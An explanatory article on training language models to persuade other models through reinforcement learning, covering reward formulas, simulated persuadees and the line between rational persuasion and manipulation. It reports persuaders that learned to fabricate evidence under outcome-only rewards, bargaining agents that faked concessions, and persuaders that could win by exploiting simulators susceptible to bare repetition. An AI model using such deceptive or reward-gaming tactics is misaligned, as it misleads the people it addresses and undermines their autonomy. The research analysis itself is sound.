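# Training language-model persuaders with reinforcement learning: rewards, opponent modelling and manipulative argument

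## What it means to train a model to persuade

Researchers can train a language model to persuade by having it argue with a second model, measuring how much the second model's stated opinion changes, and adjusting the first model to make the successful kinds of argument more likely. The model being trained is the *persuader*. The model or person it argues with is the *persuadee*, and the persuadee's *stance* is its reported level of agreement with a claim. The method grew out of research on bargaining programs and charity appeals, and since 2025 researchers have applied it to open argument on almost any controversial topic.

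*ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2026) reproduces a shortened version of a typical conversation, in which one model tries to persuade another that raising the minimum wage to $15 an hour would increase unemployment and hurt small businesses. The persuader, a small model with three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour), first argued that the increase would burden labour-intensive trades such as retail and hospitality, where firms might have to cut jobs to survive. The persuadee, a larger model called Qwen2.5-7B, replied that the concern was valid but that moderate increases had not consistently led to job losses, since many businesses adapt through small price rises or lower staff turnover. In its last reply, two rounds later, the persuadee agreed that an abrupt rise could have undesired results, and its measured agreement with the claim rose by 0.375 on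 a scale from 0 to 1. When the same persuader argued the same claim to two other models, Phi-4's agreement did not change and Llama 3.1's fell by 0.25.

### The training loop

That conversation shows a persuader after training. During training, exchanges like it run thousands of times, and each one supplies a small correction.

Han and colleagues took their training topics from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to challenge them, and had another model turn each topic into two opposite claims. Each conversation starts with one of these claims, and the persuadee's instructions lead it to disagree at first. The persuader reads the claim and the conversation so far, writes a private plan, and then writes an argument of at most 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). The persuadee sees only the argument and replies to it.

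A separate prompt then asks the persuadee to pick one of five answers, from "Agree" to "Disagree", about the claim and then about its opposite. It asks about both because language models sometimes agree with both. The two answers combine into one agreement score, and the change in that score since the persuader's last turn determines the *reward*, a number that grades the argument. (The formulas are given later, under "Rewarding a change of stance".) An algorithm then adjusts the persuader's parameters, but not the persuadee's, to make highly rewarded arguments more probable. Researchers usually evaluate the trained persuader by the *agreement shift*, which is the persuadee's agreement after the whole conversation minus its agreement before.

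Training a model to persuade does not require a large laboratory. The run took roughly 22 hours on five graphics cards, with 200 updates of about 400 seconds each.

### Reinforcement learning for a language model

This kind of training is called reinforcement learning. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains it with a thermostat that must hold a room at 70°F. At first the thermostat switches the heater on and off at random. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise, and over many attempts it learns to heat the room when it is cold. The rule for choosing an action in each situation is called the *policy*. For a persuader, the policy is the language model. The situation is the claim and the conversation so far, and the action is the next argument. One attempt, played out and scored, is called a *rollout*.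 A persuader already writes fluent English before this training starts, so its first actions are not random like the thermostat's.

Experimenters have set much the same incentive for people. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), human persuaders earned a bonus of $1.00 for every twenty percentage points by which they moved the other participant, up to $5.00. This is an *outcome-only reward*, which depends on how far the persuadee moved and not on how the persuader moved them. Its weakness in long conversations is that a concession in the first turn may have its effect only in the third. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treats such delayed consequences as one of the defining difficulties of the field. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) adds that a final yes or no cannot show whether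 the persuader found the persuadee's real concern or was lucky. One solution is a *process reward*, which is given for progress at each turn.

A shift of 0.2 is a good result on a hard topic but a poor one on an easy topic, so the algorithms subtract a baseline from each reward. The baseline is an estimate of the reward expected in that situation, and the difference is called the *advantage*. Training makes text with a positive advantage more probable and text with a negative advantage less probable.

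Two algorithms dominate, and they differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, to predict the expected reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model make several attempts at the same task and compares them with one another. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the practical motive: the critic is typically as large as the model under training, and GRPO does without it. In its usual form, the advantage of attempt *i* in a group is

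Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose four opening arguments on one claim earn rewards of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. The mean is 0.15, so only the argument that earned 0.4 becomes more probable. If the persuadee never changed its position and all four earned nothing, every advantage would be zero and the persuader would learn nothing from them. Both algorithms also clip each update. Once the probability of a piece of text has risen or fallen by a set proportion, changing it further in the same direction no longer improves the objective. This stops one lucky batch from changing the model too much.

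Han and colleagues used PPO. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a persuader that plays the prosecutor in historical criminal trials. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) tried both algorithms.

A further term keeps the persuader near its starting point. With π for the model under training, π₀ for the model as it was at the start, x for the prompt and y for the text that π writes, training maximises

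E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)]

and E stands for an average over many rollouts. The second term is the *KL penalty*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence. It grows as the trained model comes to favour text that the original model would have found improbable, and β sets its strength. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early use of the penalty on language models, gives several reasons for it. The penalty preserves variety, keeps the text coherent and on topic, and holds the model within the range where the reward still measures what its designers meant. That last reason applies with some force to persuaders, because odd text might shift a simulated persuadee and leave a person cold.

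However, the penalty does not guard against lying. It measures distance from the original model, which may itself have been likely to write a fluent false sentence. The penalty can also have very little weight. Han and colleagues set its coefficient, β, to 0.001, while the main reward ranges from −1 to 1.

### Why imitation is different

A simpler way to teach a model is *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains it to reproduce good examples. Han and colleagues compared this method with reinforcement learning. They let the untrained model argue, kept conversations in which the persuadee had moved in the right direction, and fine-tuned the model on 5,000 of them. Against the persuadee used in training, the untrained Qwen2.5-3B achieved an average agreement shift of 8.4 points out of 100 across three collections of topics. Fine-tuning raised this to 10.1 and reinforcement learning to 14.7. For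 Llama 3.2-3B, the corresponding figures were 10.1, 10.5 and 19.0.

Han and colleagues attribute the weak result to fine-tuning being a static approach. The examples came from the untrained model, so the fine-tuned model could only learn to do more of what it already did. A conversation that barely moved the persuadee counted as much as one that moved it a long way, and the model learned nothing from failures because the filter had removed them. Reinforcement learning uses the failures too, and the persuader generates new arguments to test as it changes. The comparison does not fully test imitation in general, because a stricter filter or examples from a stronger persuader might well have narrowed the gap.

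### From bargaining to open argument

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) had already found imitation limiting in a bargaining task. For *Deal or No Deal?*, they collected 5,808 dialogues in which pairs of people divided a few books, hats and balls that each person valued differently. A program trained to imitate these dialogues wrote fluent English but compromised too readily. The researchers then had a copy of the program bargain with the original and rewarded the copy for the points it won. When they updated both at once, the language drifted away from human language, so they froze the original and trained the copy with one imitation update after every four reinforcement updates.

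Against the imitator, the new agent averaged 7.1 points out of 10 to its partner's 4.2. Against people, it reached a deal in 67.3% of conversations, compared with 76.5% for the imitator, and averaged 4.3 points, compared with the imitator's 4.7, when failed talks counted as zero. The goal-driven agents tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, and people often preferred to leave with nothing rather than give in, a reaction that the simulated partner reproduced poorly. Lewis and colleagues also found agents that, without being programmed to, asked for an item worth nothing to them and later gave it up as a supposed concession.

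Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Persuasion for Good*, distinguish persuasion from negotiation by its goal, which is to change one person's attitude or decision rather than to reach an agreement between two sides. They recorded 1,017 conversations in which one paid online worker tried to get another to give part of the task payment to the charity Save the Children. In a subset, they labelled ten strategies, including logical appeals, emotional appeals and personal stories. Of the 236 persuadees who agreed to donate, 88 gave nothing, so agreement was an unreliable sign of action. This matters when a persuader is rewarded for what the persuadee reports.

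Persuading someone to donate became a standard task. *The Future of Cognitive Strategy-enhanced Persuasive Dialogue Agents* (2024), a survey, describes a reinforcement-learning system with five separate rewards, including ones for politeness and for not repeating itself. In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng et al., 2026), the policy picks one of 27 named strategies at each turn. Its reward depends on whether the persuadee agrees to donate and on the final donation, with a penalty if the persuadee changes their mind.

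The general persuaders that appeared from 2025 compose the whole argument, on whatever claim they receive, instead of choosing from a fixed set of options. Cheng and You trained a three-billion-parameter model against a single persuadee. It also improved against two unfamiliar ones, though its gains stayed below those of the leading large models. By October 2026, researchers were also using the persuadee's internals in training. The method in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* computes a reward after every turn from the probabilities the persuadee assigns to possible answers.

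### Who wants a persuader

Some of the demand for persuasive models comes from the people they would persuade. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, cite educational coaching and weight management, where customers accept persuasion because they want the result. Other uses serve a seller or a cause. Wei and colleagues mention price negotiation and charitable giving, as well as programs that promote wellness. Han and colleagues say that persuading language models is also becoming a practical task, as companies and academic conferences use models in customer service and peer review.

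Safety researchers want persuaders for testing models. In *Persuade Me if You Can*, Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025) have models persuade one another automatically to measure how persuasive each one is and how easily it is persuaded, including of misinformation. Human studies of the same questions are slow and expensive. A developer may also train a persuader unintentionally. Wei and colleagues observe that developers now train leading models on tasks such as running a company or negotiating, where doing well partly depends on influencing other parties.

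### Rational persuasion and manipulation

Whether a model's persuasion is objectionable depends largely on its methods. El-Sayed and colleagues call a model's output rationally persuasive if it is likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They call it manipulative if it exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's autonomy or the quality of their decision. Deception, which instils false beliefs, is one form of manipulation, but a model can also manipulate someone by playing on their guilt without saying anything false.

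The definition concerns the process of persuasion, not its outcome, so rational persuasion can still lead to harm. For example, someone may be given excellent reasons to cook a child a nutritious meal and have no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

Autonomy is a hard concept to apply when the persuadee is itself a model, so a narrower working definition is more useful. A *manipulative argument* tries to change a stance by falsehood, distortion or pressure rather than by reasons the persuadee could check. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that manipulation is hard to separate from rational persuasion in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound health research and shames the client's body in the same session. They also count technical language that the listener cannot follow as manipulation disguised as reasoning. Framing can be hard to classify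 too, since a doctor can affect a patient differently by describing the same data as a survival rate or a mortality rate. Fitting an argument to the listener is mostly harmless, as when one traveller hears that the train is fast and another that it is clean, but the same skill helps a persuader frighten an anxious person.

Selective use of true facts is perhaps the most awkward case for anyone training a persuader. An argument about the minimum wage could cite only studies that found job losses, and every sentence in it would still pass a fact-check. El-Sayed and colleagues class such cherry-picking as a change to the environment in which a person chooses, a category they rate as less risky than outright deception. They also grant that every speaker has to arrange information somehow. The arrangement becomes manipulative when, for instance, it exploits a bias to hide the most relevant facts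 or distract from them. Applying that test requires knowing what the persuader left out, which the argument alone does not reveal.

The audience's expectations also matter. In the trials that Wei and colleagues use, the prosecutor's job is to select evidence from a fixed list, and fabrication means adding evidence not on the list. Jurors expect a one-sided case from a prosecutor, but a patient who asks for health advice has no reason to expect one.

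An outcome-only reward reflects none of these distinctions. The persuader gets the same reward for citing a real study as for inventing one if both move the persuadee equally far. Wei and colleagues found that training on such a reward increased fabrications more than fourfold.

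## The simulated persuadee and how closely it resembles a person

A persuader learns to use whatever arguments persuade the simulated persuadee it trains against. How well those arguments would work on a person depends on how the simulated persuadee is built and how closely its reactions match a person's.

### A prompted persuadee and its agreement score

The simplest persuadee is an ordinary chat model with a few lines of instruction. Han and colleagues call the persuader Alice and the persuadee Bob so that each model can tell its own lines from the other's. Bob's instructions describe a sensible AI agent that may support or oppose the claim and should consider the quality of Alice's arguments. Like Alice, Bob plans privately before replying, and can then object, point out a fallacy or make a new argument.

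The researchers credit this prompt with making the persuadee disagree at first, although the printed version contains no instruction for Bob to oppose anything. The three persuadee models did start with low average agreement, between 18 and 33 out of 100 across three collections of topics.

To measure Bob's stance, the researchers count the five possible answers from 0 for "Disagree" to 4 for "Agree". With s(Q) for the answer about the claim, Q, and s(not Q) for the answer about its opposite, the balanced agreement score is

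S = 0.5 + (s(Q) − s(not Q)) / 8

Suppose Q is the claim that a $15 minimum wage will increase unemployment. A persuadee that answers "Partly Disagree" (1) to Q and "Partly Agree" (3) to its opposite scores 0.5 − 2/8 = 0.25. If it later answers "Neutral" (2) to Q and "Partly Disagree" (1) to the opposite, it scores 0.625, and the agreement shift is 0.375. The score can take nine values, 0.125 apart, and the scores for a claim and its opposite add to 1.

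Including the opposite claim limits the credit a persuader gets when the persuadee merely becomes more agreeable. If the persuadee moves from its first pair of answers to "Agree" for both claims, a score based on Q alone would rise from 0.25 to 1, but the balanced score rises only to 0.5. The persuader still gets some credit for leading the persuadee to contradict itself. The score also cannot distinguish agreeing with both claims from being neutral about both, since each gives 0.5.

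In this kind of conversation, some models are much easier to persuade than others. The same untrained three-billion-parameter persuader shifted Phi-4 by an average of 21.5 points out of 100 and Llama 3.1 by 5.4. Both persuadees received the same instructions, so the difference came from the models themselves.

### PersuArena's hidden profiles

PersuArena, the simulation environment in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, leaves less to the model's own habits. Each persuadee has a written profile that the persuader never sees. It sets out what motivates the character, how far they trust the persuader's ability, goodwill and integrity, and a secret that bears on the decision. It also assigns one of four kinds of resistance:

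- *Entrenched belief* is a firm conviction that only evidence will shift.
- *Identity threat* arises when the position is part of how the character sees themselves, so that they need a way to change course without losing face.
- *Autonomy resistance* is a reaction to pressure, however good the argument, and it eases when the character has a real choice.
- *Ambivalent avoidance* comes from competing wishes that the character has not sorted out.

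In one scenario, a hospital's chief medical officer must convince Dr Marcus Webb, who runs critical care, to give up a sepsis protocol he helped to develop. Webb's resistance is an entrenched belief. His profile has him attack the new protocol's statistics and object that the trial patients were unlike his own. He also hides that an internal review linked two complications in the past year to his protocol, and he fears that a change would reopen the review. The medical officer knows that the hospital could lose its trauma designation if he refuses. This is her strongest argument, but Webb becomes more hostile at any hint of an administrative motive, and she can learn this only by talking to him.

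The character is also meant to change over the conversation. Directive language and repeated arguments are supposed to increase its resistance, and a strategy that the persuader has used more than twice without progress should permanently stop working. Trust is meant to fall faster than it rises, as is well documented in people.

A PersuArena persuadee gives a decision instead of a rating. Every reply ends in one of five states:

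- *Accept* means that the character has no remaining concerns and commits.
- *Conditional accept* means that the character would commit once one outside item, such as a price quote, has been checked.
- *Reject* is a refusal on the merits.
- *Pending* is the default, in which the character is still asking questions or objecting.
- *Conclude – pending* ends the conversation without an answer, because it has stalled or the character wants time to think.

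The persuadee decides by working through a fixed list of checks. It looks first for a stalled conversation, then for a concrete request, then for a conflict with the character's values, and finally at whether the persuader has dealt with each concern. A vague promise to sort something out later does not count as dealing with a concern. A first rejection is not final, and after a conditional acceptance the persuader has about two more exchanges to obtain a full one. The software deletes any decision label that the persuader writes, so the persuader cannot fake a success.

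Despite all this structure, the growing resistance and the loss of trust exist only as text. No variable in the program records how much trust remains. The persuadee, usually the model Qwen3-14B, rereads the conversation at each turn and acts as its instructions suggest. It does at least move in both directions. With every persuader that the designers tested, at least 15% of turns left the persuadee less receptive than before, judged by its answers to short questions about the conversation. With an untrained persuader the share was 36%. (The rewards built on those answers come later, under "Rewarding progress during a conversation".)

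It is reasonable to require a simulated person to move in both directions, but meeting that requirement does not show that a real person would lose patience at the same points. A language model wrote the scenarios and profiles, and the designers did not ask people to validate the profiles. They say PersuArena is for controlled training and do not claim human-level fidelity.

### What human raters confirmed

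Han and colleagues did compare their persuadee with human judgment. They took 100 conversations between the trained persuader and Qwen2.5-7B, 20 ending in each of the five answers, and asked human experts to infer the persuadee's attitude from the dialogue alone. The experts chose the same answer as the model 78% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for lucky matches, was 0.725. Its formula is

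κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than guessing. Because the sample contained each answer equally often, a guess would match 20% of the time, and (0.78 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.725.

The researchers take this as support for using models as persuadees. It does show that the self-reported score fits what the persuadee wrote, which it must do to be useful as a reward. But the persuadee chooses its answer after rereading the conversation, and the experts read the same conversation. If a persuadee drops a firm opinion because the persuader repeated a slogan, and says so clearly, a careful reader will label the conversation correctly, but nobody in the study had to judge whether a person would have given in.

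### Whether the same arguments move models and people

Answering that question requires real people who read an argument and then reported whether it had changed their minds. ChangeMyView, the forum that supplied Han and colleagues' training topics, has many such people, because users who post there award a symbol called a delta to any reply that changed their view.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, assembled 3,016 pairs of replies from the forum. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one earned a delta, and it did so without further exchange. Eight models then played the post's author, saw each reply separately and decided whether it had changed "their" view.

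The models agreed only slightly with the real authors, with kappa ranging from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Half of the replies had earned a delta, so a coin toss would have been wrong 50% of the time, while the models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time. These figures are compatible with Han and colleagues' 0.725, because Han's experts had to say what a model had concluded, whereas Chen's models had to reach the same conclusion as a particular person.

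The models also erred in different directions, although their overall error rates were similar. GLM-4.7 was resistant, rejecting a reply that had persuaded the author in 31% of all its judgments and accepting one that had not in 13%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was receptive, and the corresponding figures were 8% and 38%. Qwen2.5-32B was also receptive, but the larger Qwen2.5-72B, from the same family, was resistant. A persuader would therefore face a very different listener depending on which of these models it was trained against.

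Chen and colleagues looked for the features behind these judgments. People and models both favoured replies that were longer or included links. People were also more likely to award a delta when a reply used words that were not in the original post, whereas the models preferred replies that stayed close to the post. Confident wording helped persuade people but had no reliable effect on the models. Purely emotional appeals succeeded with people 42% of the time and with the models 24%, although only about 1% of replies relied on emotion alone. When a reply combined appeals to credibility, such as personal experience or expert sources, with other kinds of appeal, the models gave the credibility appeals more weight than people did.

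This suggests that a persuader rewarded by such models would learn to stay on topic and cite credentials, but would have too little incentive to look for new arguments. It would probably also underuse emotional appeals. That might make it less manipulative than a persuader trained on people, although appeals to invented authorities can also mislead.

All eight models became more resistant when Chen and colleagues asked them to predict the author's reaction as outside observers rather than respond in the first person. Gemini's errors almost reversed, with 38% of its judgments wrongly rejecting a reply and 9% wrongly accepting one. The researchers link the first-person result to sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with whoever is addressing them. Training loops normally put the persuadee in the first-person position.

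Some of the disagreement with people has more ordinary causes. An author's reaction depends on a life history that the models never saw, and a reply without a delta may have persuaded the author after a follow-up exchange. The study also does not report how well other people would predict the deltas, so it is hard to say how far 0.178 falls short of what is possible. However, the models agreed with one another (kappas between 0.19 and 0.55) more than any of them agreed with people. This suggests that they share a way of judging arguments that differs from the human one, since random noise in the human labels would not produce that pattern.

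### Starting opinions and the size of changes

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) made a closer comparison by giving models the same information that the researchers had about each of 391 participants in the UK. Participants rated their stance on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, read three Reddit comments on each topic, and then rated their stance again. Six models simulated each participant individually, using the person's demographic details, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and actual starting stance, along with the same comments.

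Under these favourable conditions, five of the six models showed no significant bias towards one side. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in this measure, so a model with little bias can still be wrong about individuals. GPT-5-Mini had the smallest average difference from the participants, 0.011 on the five-point scale, but its typical error for an individual was 0.82. Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest individual error, averaging 0.64, while Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.90. Larger models within a family tended to do better, but newer and more capable models did not always.

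People also often kept exactly the stance they had started with. The models changed theirs more often, but tended to move less than the people who did change, and most of the models gave too many neutral answers. This makes the simulated audience unrealistically responsive, so a persuader in training earns a small reward for many arguments that would have had no effect on a person.

Pohl and colleagues also asked participants to rank the three comments by how convincing they were. For all six models, the correlation between the model's rankings and the participants' was close to zero (−0.04 to 0.02). Participants disagreed strongly about which comments were convincing, but the models tended to rank the same comments highly whichever participant they were simulating, so changing the persona did not produce the variety of a real audience. Removing all the demographic and personality details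 made no consistent difference to accuracy.

The starting stance mattered far more. When the models had to guess it from the other information, they produced too few strong opinions, and all six then failed to predict where people ended up. Pohl and colleagues warn that such errors can accumulate over several rounds, which they call *simulation drift*, because each simulated change begins from the result of the last one. Multi-turn persuasion has the same structure, and the persuadees in Han's experiments and in PersuArena start from a stance produced by a model or a prompt rather than one a real person reported.

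An earlier replication, *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026), found similar weaknesses. Twelve models were given the demographic and personality details of 341 people who had rated political statements, seen other participants' responses and then been allowed to revise their ratings. The models guessed the initial ratings poorly. The best correlation with the real ones was 0.31, for Llama 3.3 70B.

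The models also changed their ratings more than people did, and in 11 of the 12 cases the changes followed the other participants' average more closely. The correlation between the change and the distance from that average was about 0.32 for people and around 0.5 for several models. This experiment measured conformity to other people's positions more than the response to an argument, but the tendency is a problem in either setting, because a persuader will earn reward simply for stating a position if the persuadee drifts towards whatever it hears.

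### Giving the persuadee explicit beliefs

One way to correct an over-responsive persuadee is to stop letting the language model decide how far the persuadee's belief moves. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* began by recording how people change their minds during a conversation. Its platform, PersuasionTrace, asked participants to rate their belief from 0 to 100 after every message from GPT-5. In one analysis of 84 such records, 44 people barely changed their belief, while the other 40 made a large early shift and then moved part of the way back.

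The researchers then built a persuadee around a Bayesian network, a set of beliefs connected by probabilities. For the claim that social media make people stupid, one of the connected beliefs might be that short videos reduce attention span. Each of the persuader's messages goes through three steps:

1. A language model divides the message into separate arguments. For each one, it marks which beliefs the argument concerns, which way it points, and how far it relies on logic, emotion or authority.
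2. A fixed rule raises or lowers the probabilities of those beliefs. The size of the change depends on the argument's relevance and on how susceptible this persuadee is to that kind of appeal.
3. A language model writes the reply from the updated beliefs.

The researchers compared this persuadee with two prompted ones. One was an ordinary model playing the role of the persuadee. The other had the network in its prompt but did not use the update rule.

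| Measure | Bayesian persuadee | Prompted, with the network | Prompted, plain | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness score (0–100, higher is better) | 81.3 | 64.2 | 64.7 | 80.0 |
| Error in predicting a person's beliefs (lower is better) | 0.143 | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.151 |
| Gap between arguing for and against (lower is better) | 0.077 | 0.236 | 0.154 | not measured |
| Extra movement from bare repetition (lower is better) | −0.069 | +0.098 | +0.076 | not measured |

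The human-likeness score is the most striking result and needs the most caution. Another language model, GPT-5.4, read 50 conversations from each source along with the belief ratings and graded how human the persuadee seemed. These grades reflect a model's idea of human behaviour and don't measure how closely the persuadee resembles real people, a particular concern because models judge persuasion so differently from people.

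The test in the second row measures more directly how closely a simulated persuadee resembles a person. Before and after a conversation, 76 people reported their beliefs about one claim and several related points. The researchers started each simulated persuadee from similar beliefs and measured how far its final beliefs were from a real person's. The three simulators were almost equally accurate. Another person with similar starting beliefs was a slightly worse predictor than any of them, which shows how differently people can react to similar conversations. The researchers describe this test as a pilot.

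The remaining rows show faults in the prompted persuadees. The third compares how far a persuadee moves when the persuader argues for a claim and when it argues against it, from mirrored starting points. On whether felons should regain the vote, the persuadee with the network in its prompt went from 0.01 to 0.93 when the persuader argued in favour, but did not move from 0.99 when the persuader argued against. A persuader trained against such a persuadee would learn to treat an argument as strong when the persuadee was simply biased towards its conclusion.

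For the last row, the researchers replaced the persuader with a program that repeated the same sentence every turn, saying either that the claim was true or that it was false. On average, this moved both prompted persuadees further than GPT-5's arguments did. In a conversation about government censorship of the internet, GPT-5 moved the plain persuadee's score from 0.027 to 0.030, while repetition moved it to 0.92. Repetition moved the Bayesian persuadee less than GPT-5's arguments did. The researchers did not test repetition on people, but it would be surprising if people found it more convincing than GPT-5's arguments.

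The fault changes which persuader looks best. In a ranking with five leading models, the repeating program came first with one prompted persuadee, second with the other and last with the Bayesian one. Reinforcement learning exploits this kind of weakness, so a persuader trained against either prompted persuadee, with no penalty for repeating itself, could score well by restating the claim.

Bayesian persuadees are harder to produce in large numbers. The researchers built networks for 27 claims and acknowledge that building one for each claim may be impractical; Han and colleagues' training set has about 18,200 claims. The Bayesian persuadee also leaves out much of what makes people resist persuasion, including trust and threats to identity, which PersuArena tries to represent through its profiles.

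### Training simulators on equations

A more general approach is to model how a persuadee changes its mind using an equation that applies to any topic. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests several such equations from economics and cognitive science on trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The prosecution presents evidence over three rounds. A model playing the court gives a probability that the defendant is guilty and decides whether to convict.

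The starting point is Bayes' rule, which describes how a perfectly consistent reasoner responds to evidence. In terms of odds, it multiplies the odds of guilt before the evidence (the prior odds) by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if they are innocent. Grether's α-β model adds two exponents:

new odds = (likelihood ratio)^β × (prior odds)^α

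When both exponents are 1, this is Bayes' rule. Suppose the court begins with a 20% belief in guilt (odds of 0.25) and hears evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8. The new odds are 2, a belief of 67%. The belief would reach only 41% if the court underreacted to evidence, with β = 0.5, and 80% if it instead neglected its prior belief, with α = 0.5.

Another equation, affine distortion, mixes the Bayesian answer with a reference belief:

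new belief = χ × reference belief + (1 − χ) × Bayesian belief

If the reference is the prior belief of 20% and χ is 0.5, the court in the example reaches 43%. In *motivated updating*, the court instead chooses χ by weighing accuracy against its wish to stay near its prior belief.

Cheng and colleagues first put these rules into prompts, and report that large models could approximate them but small ones could not. When the strongest evidence came first, GPT-5's conviction rate after one round was 87% under Bayes' rule and, as expected, lower under affine distortion, at 26%. The rate for the small Llama 3.1 8B fell only from 47% to 41%. But the rate for GPT-OSS-120B, also a large model, rose slightly, from 93.5% to 97.5%. All the models were still sensitive to the order of the evidence when told to follow Bayes' rule, under which order should make no difference.

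For small models, the researchers trained the persuadee itself with reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 minus the distance between the model's stated belief and the belief given by the equation. They trained three models with seven or eight billion parameters on a mixture of rules. The models' average error fell by 26.5% on settings of these rules that were more extreme than those used in training. Qwen2.5-7B's error, for example, fell from 0.266 to 0.170.

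That improvement is in following the equations, which does not establish that they describe people. The nearest test of that used historical verdicts from 446 court sessions, covering 56,623 cases. The researchers estimated α and β for each session from its own verdicts and put them into the prompt. For the stronger models, this matched the real verdicts about 4.7% to 9.1% better than a prompt describing the judge's persona, but the estimates gave the method information about the court's behaviour that a persona description lacks. A trial is also an unusual kind of persuasion, with formal evidence and only two possible outcomes.

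The equations may be most useful for varying the simulated persuadees. Cheng and colleagues trained small persuaders either against Bayesian courts alone or against courts that followed several rules. The second group produced 2.5% to 12% more belief change, and the advantage held against GPT-5-mini, which had not been trained to follow any of the equations. A range of imperfect persuadees may therefore be easier to build than one accurate persuadee. However, GPT-5-mini is also a model, so the advantage might not carry over to people.

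## Rewarding a change of stance

The designers must decide how much to reward a change in the persuadee's reported stance. The simplest reward would be the change itself, so that a rise of 0.25 in agreement would always give a reward of 0.25. Han and colleagues instead made the reward depend on the persuadee's initial stance, and Cheng and You took theirs from an economic theory of persuasion.

### ToMAP's persuasion reward

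With S for the persuadee's balanced agreement score before an argument and S′ for its score after replying to that argument, the reward is

r = (S′ − S) / (1 − S) if agreement rises or stays the same

r = (S′ − S) / S if agreement falls

The formula divides a gain by the distance from the old score to 1, and a loss by the distance from the old score to 0, so the reward always lies between −1 and 1. A move from 0.25 to 0.50 covers a third of the distance to full agreement and gives a reward of 0.33. A move from 0.75 to 1.00 is the same size but covers all the remaining distance, so it gives a reward of 1. A fall from 0.25 to 0.125 takes the persuadee halfway to complete disagreement and gives a reward of −0.5.

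Han and colleagues give two reasons for this design. It keeps the reward within fixed limits, and it reflects their intuition that agreement is harder to raise when it is already high. The value of a single step of 0.125 varies a great deal:

| Agreement before | Reward for one step up | Reward for one step down |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.14 | −1 |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.17 |
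| 0.875 | 1 | −0.14 |

The persuadee used in training starts at about 0.25 on ChangeMyView topics. At that score, the penalty for lowering agreement by one step is three times the reward for raising it by one. Suppose an argument has a 60% chance of raising agreement by one step and a 40% chance of lowering it by one. On average it raises agreement by 0.025, but its average reward is 0.6 × 0.167 − 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.1. An argument with no effect would receive a reward of 0, so training would favour it.

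In general, a gamble of this kind breaks even when its chance of success is 1 − S, which is 75% at a score of 0.25 and 25% at a score of 0.75. The formula therefore encourages more risk-taking with a friendly persuadee than with a hostile one. The agreement shift that Han and colleagues use for evaluation has no such bias.

The formula breaks down only when the persuadee already agrees completely and continues to do so, because both the gain and the room for gain are then zero. Han and colleagues set the reward to 0 for a case they call undefined. They give the score in that case as 0 in a footnote, but the formula works normally at a score of 0, so they presumably meant 1.

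### Why training takes one turn at a time

Han and colleagues found it difficult to optimise a whole conversation at once, and judged that this would need a much more complex design. They therefore treat each turn as a separate task, so a conversation with three arguments provides three training examples.

Rewarding each turn separately makes it easier to tell which argument worked. Suppose agreement starts at 0.25, stays there after the first argument, rises to 0.50 after the second and falls to 0.375 after the third. A single reward for the whole conversation would be positive and would encourage all three arguments. The turn-by-turn rewards are 0, 0.33 and −0.25, so training encourages the second argument and discourages the third.

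However, the first argument receives no reward even if it made the second more persuasive, so a persuader trained this way has no direct incentive to plan ahead.

The persuadee also replies to the argument before its stance is measured. If it comes up with a new objection while replying and this stops it from agreeing, the argument earns less reward. This is reasonable, since an argument that invites an obvious objection is weak, but it also makes the reward noisier. The reward arrives at every turn, but it still depends only on the outcome.

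### Why the rewards do not add up

ToMAP's rewards over a conversation do not add up to the total shift in agreement, as they would if each reward were the plain change in agreement. If a persuadee's agreement rises from 0.50 to 0.75, the persuader receives a reward of 0.5. If it then falls back to 0.50, the persuader receives −0.33. The two rewards sum to about +0.17, although the persuadee's agreement is back at its starting value.

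For a persuadee that goes from a score of a up to b and back again, the total is

(b − a)(a + b − 1) / (b(1 − a))

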